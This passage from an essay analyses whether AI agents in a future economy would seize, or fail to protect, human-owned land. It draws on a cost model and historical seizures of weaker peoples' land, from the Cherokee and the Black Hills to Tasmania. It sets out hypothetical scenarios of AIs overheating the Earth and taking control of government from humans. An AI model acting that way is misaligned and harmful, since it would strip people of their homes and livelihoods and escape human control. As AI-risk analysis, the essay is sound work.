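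This can all happen without an agent wanting anything humans own. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) concludes that data centres can add to global warming, though nobody builds them for that purpose. An agent decides whether to prevent such damage by comparing the cost of prevention with what it would lose if the damage occurred. The value of the damaged land affects that decision only if someone can make the agent pay for the damage.

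Even a court that made polluters pay in full might not save the land. Suppose keeping the Earth cool would cost the agents a fraction a of their wealth W, because they would have to limit their industry or move it into space. If they must pay for all the damage, they lose V, the value of what humans own. They prevent the damage only if V > aW, or

V/W > a

If a is 0.1 percent, preventing the heating costs 10,000 units when the agents own about 10 million, while human holdings are worth 3,000. The agents would do better to pay humans the 3,000 and let the planet heat up, which would leave humans compensated but with nowhere to live.

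A small enough human share therefore makes human property not worth taking when the cost of seizure grows in step with the agents' wealth, but it also makes that property not worth protecting when the cost of preventing damage grows in the same way.

Humans would be safer if they could forbid the damage instead of only claiming compensation, because the agents would then have to buy their consent and humans could refuse to sell. Courts might also value human lives at far more than the price of the property. Either rule would work only if the agents obeyed the courts.

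The agents might limit the heat out of self-interest, since hotter surroundings make computers harder to cool. But machines can keep running in temperatures that would kill people, so the agents might have no reason to stop until the Earth was uninhabitable for humans.

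## What happened when stronger societies met weaker landholders

Nobody has yet seen how a rich AI economy would treat land that people own, so the nearest evidence comes from the many historical encounters between wealthy, well-armed societies and weaker ones that held land. In each case it helps to ask how much the land was worth, both in absolute terms and relative to the taker's wealth, what taking it would have cost, and what the taker did.

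### When settlers bought land and when they fought for it

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models why American settlers and Native American nations sometimes bargained over land and sometimes fought for it. As in Goldstein's model of war between AIs and humans, both sides do better by settling than by fighting. The terms depend on who would win a fight, so a buyer that grows stronger pays less.

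According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, war becomes more likely when fighting gets easier for one side, perhaps because it has better weapons. It also becomes more likely when the two sides misjudge each other's strength, or when one side has no leaders who can hold its members to a deal. Anderson and McChesney found this last problem among the nomadic nations of the West.

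Truth on the Market's summary of the paper, *Raid or Trade?*, describes frequent treaties and few battles until about 1830, then mostly warfare as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change a little later, with treaties far outnumbering battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840 and battles outnumbering treaties over the next three decades.

One of the model's main explanations is the standing army, which developed during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, which gave them a reason to seek a peaceful deal. Afterwards, taxpayers paid for the fighting and settlers got the land. In the break-even condition, the cost of seizure fell for the people who gained from it, even if the country as a whole lost. An Independent Institute review of Anderson's later book reports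 the blunter claim that a standing army needed someone to fight.

Thomas Jefferson worried about the same mismatch in 1792. He wrote that a war on behalf of a few intruders would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes", and he preferred to send soldiers against the intruders. But the standing army cannot be the whole explanation, because federal troops marched the Cherokee out of Georgia in 1838, several years before the Mexican War.

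That removal also shows a weakness in the counts. The government carried it out under a treaty, so the counts include it as a treaty, not a battle. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, accepts that the United States took few acres by direct force but rejects the sharp line between raiding and trading. American negotiators used methods ranging from honest purchase through bluff, bribery and fraud to open threats, and he argues that they chose whichever got the land most cheaply.

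He illustrates this with a game in which a peaceful transfer creates gains of 10. If both bargain hard, they fight, and the United States ends up with 2 and the tribe with nothing. If only the United States bargains hard, it gets 9 and the tribe gets 1. If only the tribe does, it gets 7 and the United States gets 3. A tribe that believes the United States will fight does better to accept 1 than to fight and get nothing, so the United States could take nine tenths of the gains without a battle.

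The U.S. government paid little for Indian land. An article from the Independent Institute, citing Anderson and McChesney, puts total payments at about $800 million by the twentieth century. Spread over the 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous United States, that is about 42 cents an acre, a third of the $1.25 that the government charged settlers in 1820. Some land changed hands without payment, so the average price of the land the government bought was higher. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a theory of force on the treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the price. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) finds coercion in these dealings even where there was no war, and treaties signed under coercion count as seizures.

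### A country that grew richer and kept taking

If growing wealth made takers lose interest, the United States should have taken Native land more slowly as it became richer. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, traced the pace of land cessions in 1,855 present-day counties where a Native nation first gave up land between 1790 and 1871.

| Decade | Counties where a nation had given up land by the end of the decade | Average settlers per square mile at its start |
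|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 3% | 0.1 |
| 1810s | 34% | 1 |
| 1830s | 65% | 4 |
| 1850s | 76% | 10 |
| 1860s | 92% | 16 |

Transfers in the sample reach 100 percent in 1871 by construction, but their timing is informative. They continued while the white population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Among equally settled counties, having more settlers in a neighbouring county made a transfer more likely. The political scientist Arthur Spirling, whose work Carlos and colleagues use, scored the wording of nearly 600 land agreements and found that the terms grew harsher over the nineteenth century. In some counties the government came back for more land as many as five times.

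Much of this growth came from additional people, many of them poor. In 1820 the smallest plot the government would sell was 80 acres, for $100 in cash, when a farm worker in Massachusetts earned about a dollar a day. Families who could not pay settled illegally, sometimes on Native land. An 1807 law allowed the army to remove them, but officers rarely used it. As their numbers grew, squatters gained political power, and from 1830 Congress gave them the first right to buy the land they had occupied. A farm could matter greatly to a family without one, however wealthy the nation was. This resembles an AI economy that grows by adding poor agents more than one in which a single owner gets richer.

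The cost of seizure also fell as the country grew, whereas a proportional cost would have risen. In the 1670s, King Philip's War damaged or destroyed over half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. A century later, George Washington still advised Congress that buying Indian land would be cheaper than fighting for it. Kades argues that much of the later fall came from settlement itself, because each new settlement made the next purchase cheaper. Settlers brought smallpox, which reduced the Mohawk from about 8,100 people to 2,000 in a single epidemic, and their farms drove out the game that nearby nations hunted.

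Owners of land that few settlers wanted did better. By 1838 officials were pressing Native communities in Michigan to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. In 1850 some 6,000 still lived there, on reservations or on plots they had bought at public sales with savings from treaty payments. Carlos and colleagues think they resisted removal more successfully than nations in Georgia probably because Michigan's soil and climate attracted fewer settlers, which would mean that the land's low absolute value protected them.

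The last Seminoles in Florida were able to remain partly because they were hard to remove. The army fought the Seminoles from 1835 to 1842, then let a few hundred stay in the southern swamps. The genealogy site Access Genealogy, a weak source, lists 41,122 soldiers for this war, compared with 3,926 for the Cherokee removal. A remnant can therefore be too small to be worth chasing, but the army accepted this only after seven years of war had removed nearly everyone else.

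### Land with gold or oil under it

In the early nineteenth century the Cherokee farmed much as their white neighbours did, produced more than they consumed, and adopted a written constitution. In 1829 prospectors began a gold rush on their territory in northern Georgia. The state extended its laws over the land and gave plots to its citizens by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled in 1831 that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state, and in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but nobody enforced the second ruling. In 1835 a minority faction signed a removal treaty in exchange for about $5 million and land in present-day Oklahoma. By a common estimate, some 4,000 of 16,000 Cherokee died because of the removal.

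Georgia had wanted the Cherokee land for decades before gold was found there, and neighbouring nations whose land held no gold also lost theirs, to cotton planters. The gold brought thousands of prospectors who would not wait for the state to acquire the land.

In 1851 more than 100 nations in California signed 18 treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and reserved 8.5 million for them. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. Senator Weller of California explained that the reserved land contained minerals, and that once it paid to dig there, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". The government chose not to protect the owners against its own citizens because it expected that to take too much force.

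The Black Hills of South Dakota are the closest parallel to the tiny human holdings in this debate. An 1868 treaty reserved them for the Sioux. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, miners poured in, and within two years the government had stopped trying to keep them out. The Sioux and their allies killed General Custer and more than 250 of his men at the Little Bighorn in 1876. Congress then withheld food until the Sioux gave up the hills, and took the land in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth of the adult men, though the treaty required three quarters of them to sign.

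A federal court later valued the hills at $17.1 million at the time of the taking. The 1880 census put the nation's wealth at about $43.6 billion, so the hills were worth roughly 0.04 percent of it. That share is close to the 0.03 percent that humans own at date 2 in the earlier example, and its small size did not protect the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of the $17.1 million with interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

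The Osage had better legal protection. They bought their reservation in what is now Oklahoma, and when the government divided it into private plots in 1906, they kept the rights to its oil in common, in 2,229 equal shares. By 1923 the oil brought them about $30 million a year, roughly 0.04 percent of national income. The United States did not cancel the shares, but Congress required many Osage to have guardians, usually local white men, who controlled their spending and often stole from them. Other people married into Osage families and murdered relatives to inherit their shares. Although the oil income was tiny relative to the national economy, one share paid more than $13,000 a year in the mid-1920s, many times an ordinary worker's wage.

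In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting shares from anyone with at least half Osage ancestry. The reform came after dozens of deaths, and it worked because an outside government with little interest in the oil changed the rules.

### Conquerors who took only part

Around 1230, after the Mongols had conquered northern China, some at the court of the Great Khan Ögedei proposed clearing out the population and turning the land into pasture. The adviser Yelü Chucai answered that taxing the Chinese would bring in 500,000 ounces of silver a year and large amounts of grain and silk. Ögedei chose to tax them. This is an example of an encompassing interest, because the people were worth more alive and farming than their fields were as pasture.

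The limit did not hold for long. Within about ten years a merchant had won the right to collect the taxes by promising 2.2 million ounces of silver. The argument also depended on the Mongols having no machines that could farm the land without its people.

Assadi tells this story to show that conquerors seldom take everything. In his interview with Filan, he attributes it to the *Secret History of the Mongols* and describes Yelü as a Mongol nobleman. Yelü was a Khitan, from a people who had once ruled northern China, and the story comes from the official history of the Yuan dynasty. The source matters a little because its compilers had good reason to flatter a scholar-official, so the plan to clear the land may have been less serious than it sounds. But the Mongols did keep the Chinese farming and tax them.

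British India had more than 500 princely states, covering about two fifths of the country, whose rulers kept their thrones under British supervision. These rulers governed their own people and paid for troops, which saved the British the expense. Annexing states also risked rebellion. Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general annexed several, some on the grounds that a ruler had left no natural heir. A rebellion in 1857 nearly ended British rule in the north, and in 1858 the Crown promised to respect the rights of the princes.

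Assadi cites Hyderabad, whose royal family he says kept its lands and titles until 1948. The family did keep its throne, but in 1853 the British took control of Berar, its rich cotton district, to pay for troops stationed in the state. The princes' security depended on British rule, because the British found them useful. In 1948 the army of newly independent India took over Hyderabad. India paid pensions to the former ruling families until it abolished the payments in 1971.

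In Mexico, as Assadi says, descendants of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. The Spanish needed local lords to collect tribute and supply workers, and Tlaxcala had fought on their side. The Spanish also executed the last Aztec emperor. Ordinary people owed labour to Spanish masters while epidemics killed most of the population.

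Kades compares French and British relations with Native landowners in North America. The French mainly traded furs, and Native hunters were the best suppliers, so relations were comparatively peaceful. The British came to farm, so they replaced the forests where the hunters worked with fields and had little use for the hunters themselves. The two countries also differed in other ways, including how many settlers they sent, but the contrast fits the view that usefulness protects owners better than poverty does.

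### Small countries that nobody takes

France could quickly occupy Monaco today, but it leaves the country, whose output is about 0.3 percent of its own, alone. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868, and its neighbours leave it alone too. Barnett's remark that nobody bothers to seize a small country seems to fit both cases.

Monaco has some of the most expensive land on Earth, so low value hardly explains why France hasn't annexed it. Its worth depends on banks, residents and low taxes, most of which would disappear after an invasion. France also has easier ways than annexation to get what it wants. In 1962 it set up customs barriers around Monaco because French citizens were living there to avoid tax, and the following year Monaco agreed that most of them would pay French tax.

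Today's microstates are the ones that survived. Around 1800 the Holy Roman Empire, in and around what is now Germany, contained some 300 small territories, and by 1815 Napoleon and larger neighbours had reduced them to 39 states. Many of the princes who lost their territories kept their private estates and rank. Their power to govern was worth taking, but it was easier to leave them their houses and farms. Humans might similarly lose control of government to AIs but keep their homes, if the AIs had no better use for the land.

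Kuwait was small, but its land held nearly a tenth of the world's known oil. Iraq seized it in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out seven months later, in part because its members did not want Iraq to control that much oil. The land's high absolute value attracted both the invader and the protectors. The protectors needed a stake in the outcome and stronger armies than Iraq's, and humans in an AI economy could not count on having protectors who had either.

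### Whether total seizure is rare, and whether it pays

Assadi concluded from cases like these that total seizure is rare but becomes likelier as the gap between the two societies widens. Filan answered that even conquerors who leave people some property often enslave them or take much of what they own, and that some of this must have benefited the conquerors. Assadi doubted that slavery was the usual result even of Roman conquests, since the Romans did not take most of the land in Gaul.

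He accepts that the United States took nearly everything from Native nations but denies that this was economically rational. In his account, Jefferson's policy was to teach them modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest without harm. He says the policy was working with the Cherokee until white intruders and Andrew Jackson's racism ended it. When the United States broke its treaties, he argues, other nations learned not to trust it, which made the later wars in the West worse.

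Jackson's policy was less of a break with the past than this suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Native title to land in the state. In 1803 Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native leaders run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay.

Distrust did not stop the transfers either. In about a third of the counties that Carlos and colleagues studied, a nation first gave up land after the 1830s. Wars became more frequent, as Assadi says, but the army grew in the same decades and the frontier reached nations that were harder to negotiate with, so counting battles cannot separate the effect of distrust from these other causes.

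His argument that removal was irrational also depends on whose interests are counted. Families who won Cherokee farms in the Georgia lottery paid almost nothing for them, and the losses fell on the Cherokee, on taxpayers and on soldiers in later wars. If Assadi is right about the national accounts, removal harmed the society that carried it out but happened anyway because the people who gained could shift the losses to others. He suggested that AIs might police each other better. Filan replied that property rights are hard to restore once they break, and that it is not clear who could have policed Jackson.

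When Filan pressed him on partial seizure, Assadi agreed that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though not just, and described it as a half-forced sale. So the policy he presents as the sensible alternative still takes about nine tenths of the land. Native farmers might have lived well on the remaining tenth, but people who live only from property would lose nine tenths of their income.

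Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total seizure that benefited the seizers. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and he argues that its small population lost much of its technology and had no authorities the British could negotiate with. Settlers wanted the grassland for sheep. In the 1820s, settlers and Tasmanians killed each other until few Tasmanians remained.

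Several details need correcting. The Tasmanians, whom Assadi compares to people of half a million years ago, were modern humans whose ancestors had reached Tasmania some 40,000 years ago. Negotiation was possible, since in the early 1830s the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the surviving bands to leave. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they went because of promises Robinson made them. They were sent to Flinders Island, not Baffin Island, and most died there within a few years. Tasmanian Aboriginal communities exist today, and many descend from Tasmanian women and European seal hunters.

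The cost of the seizure also counts against the idea that takers ignore small groups. In 1830 the colony sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out a few hundred people at most. They captured two, and the operation cost about half of the colony's yearly revenue. The colonists were willing to spend heavily because the Tasmanians lived on land they wanted for pasture and were attacking farms.

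### How far the comparison carries

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI. Carvalho is concerned with human elites who own AI, and considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Carvalho argues that elites have always depended on other people's labour and military service, and that robots could end this dependence. If machines could produce the same services with less energy, the elite might see no reason to keep the rest of humanity.

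The Mongols, the British in India and the Spanish in Mexico all left people in place partly because they wanted taxes or labour. Humans living off their holdings in an AI economy could offer neither, so these cases probably make them look too safe. Their position is closer to that of Native Americans facing farmers who wanted land.

Some differences from these cases favour humans. Disease greatly helped the conquerors in the Americas, and AIs might not have a similar advantage. Assadi also stresses that Europeans and Tasmanians met suddenly and shared no law, whereas AIs would develop within human legal systems. He compares the resulting relationship to that between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach, who are vastly unequal but safe from each other.

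Living under the same law as the stronger society protected some landholders but not others. The Michigan communities that bought plots at public sales held them under the same kind of title as their white neighbours, which probably helped them keep the land. But the Cherokee argued their case in the Supreme Court and still lost their land. From 1887 the US government divided many reservations into private plots that owners could eventually sell and that states could tax. By 1934 sales, unpaid taxes and the disposal of "surplus" land had cut Native holdings from 138 million acres to 48 million. Ordinary property rights helped most where owners had money and neighbours did not badly want the land.

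Conquerors and the people they conquered were also the same species. They married, formed alliances and had children who belonged to both sides, which is how Moctezuma's descendants became Spanish nobles. AIs and humans could form alliances, but family ties between them are hard to imagine unless people upload their minds.

Ideology is harder to weigh because it encouraged both seizure and payment. Racism made Jackson and many of his voters want the land whatever it cost, and Assadi gives the same explanation for Germany's attempt to conquer eastern Europe, where buying farmland would have been far cheaper. Conscience also played some part in the payments. Congress described paying Indians for their land as a substitute, imposed by "humanity and expediency," for taking it by the sword. An AI with neither hatred nor scruples would lack one motive for removal and one reason to pay. We cannot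 tell from the historical cases which would matter more, because the conquerors were capable of both hatred and scruples.
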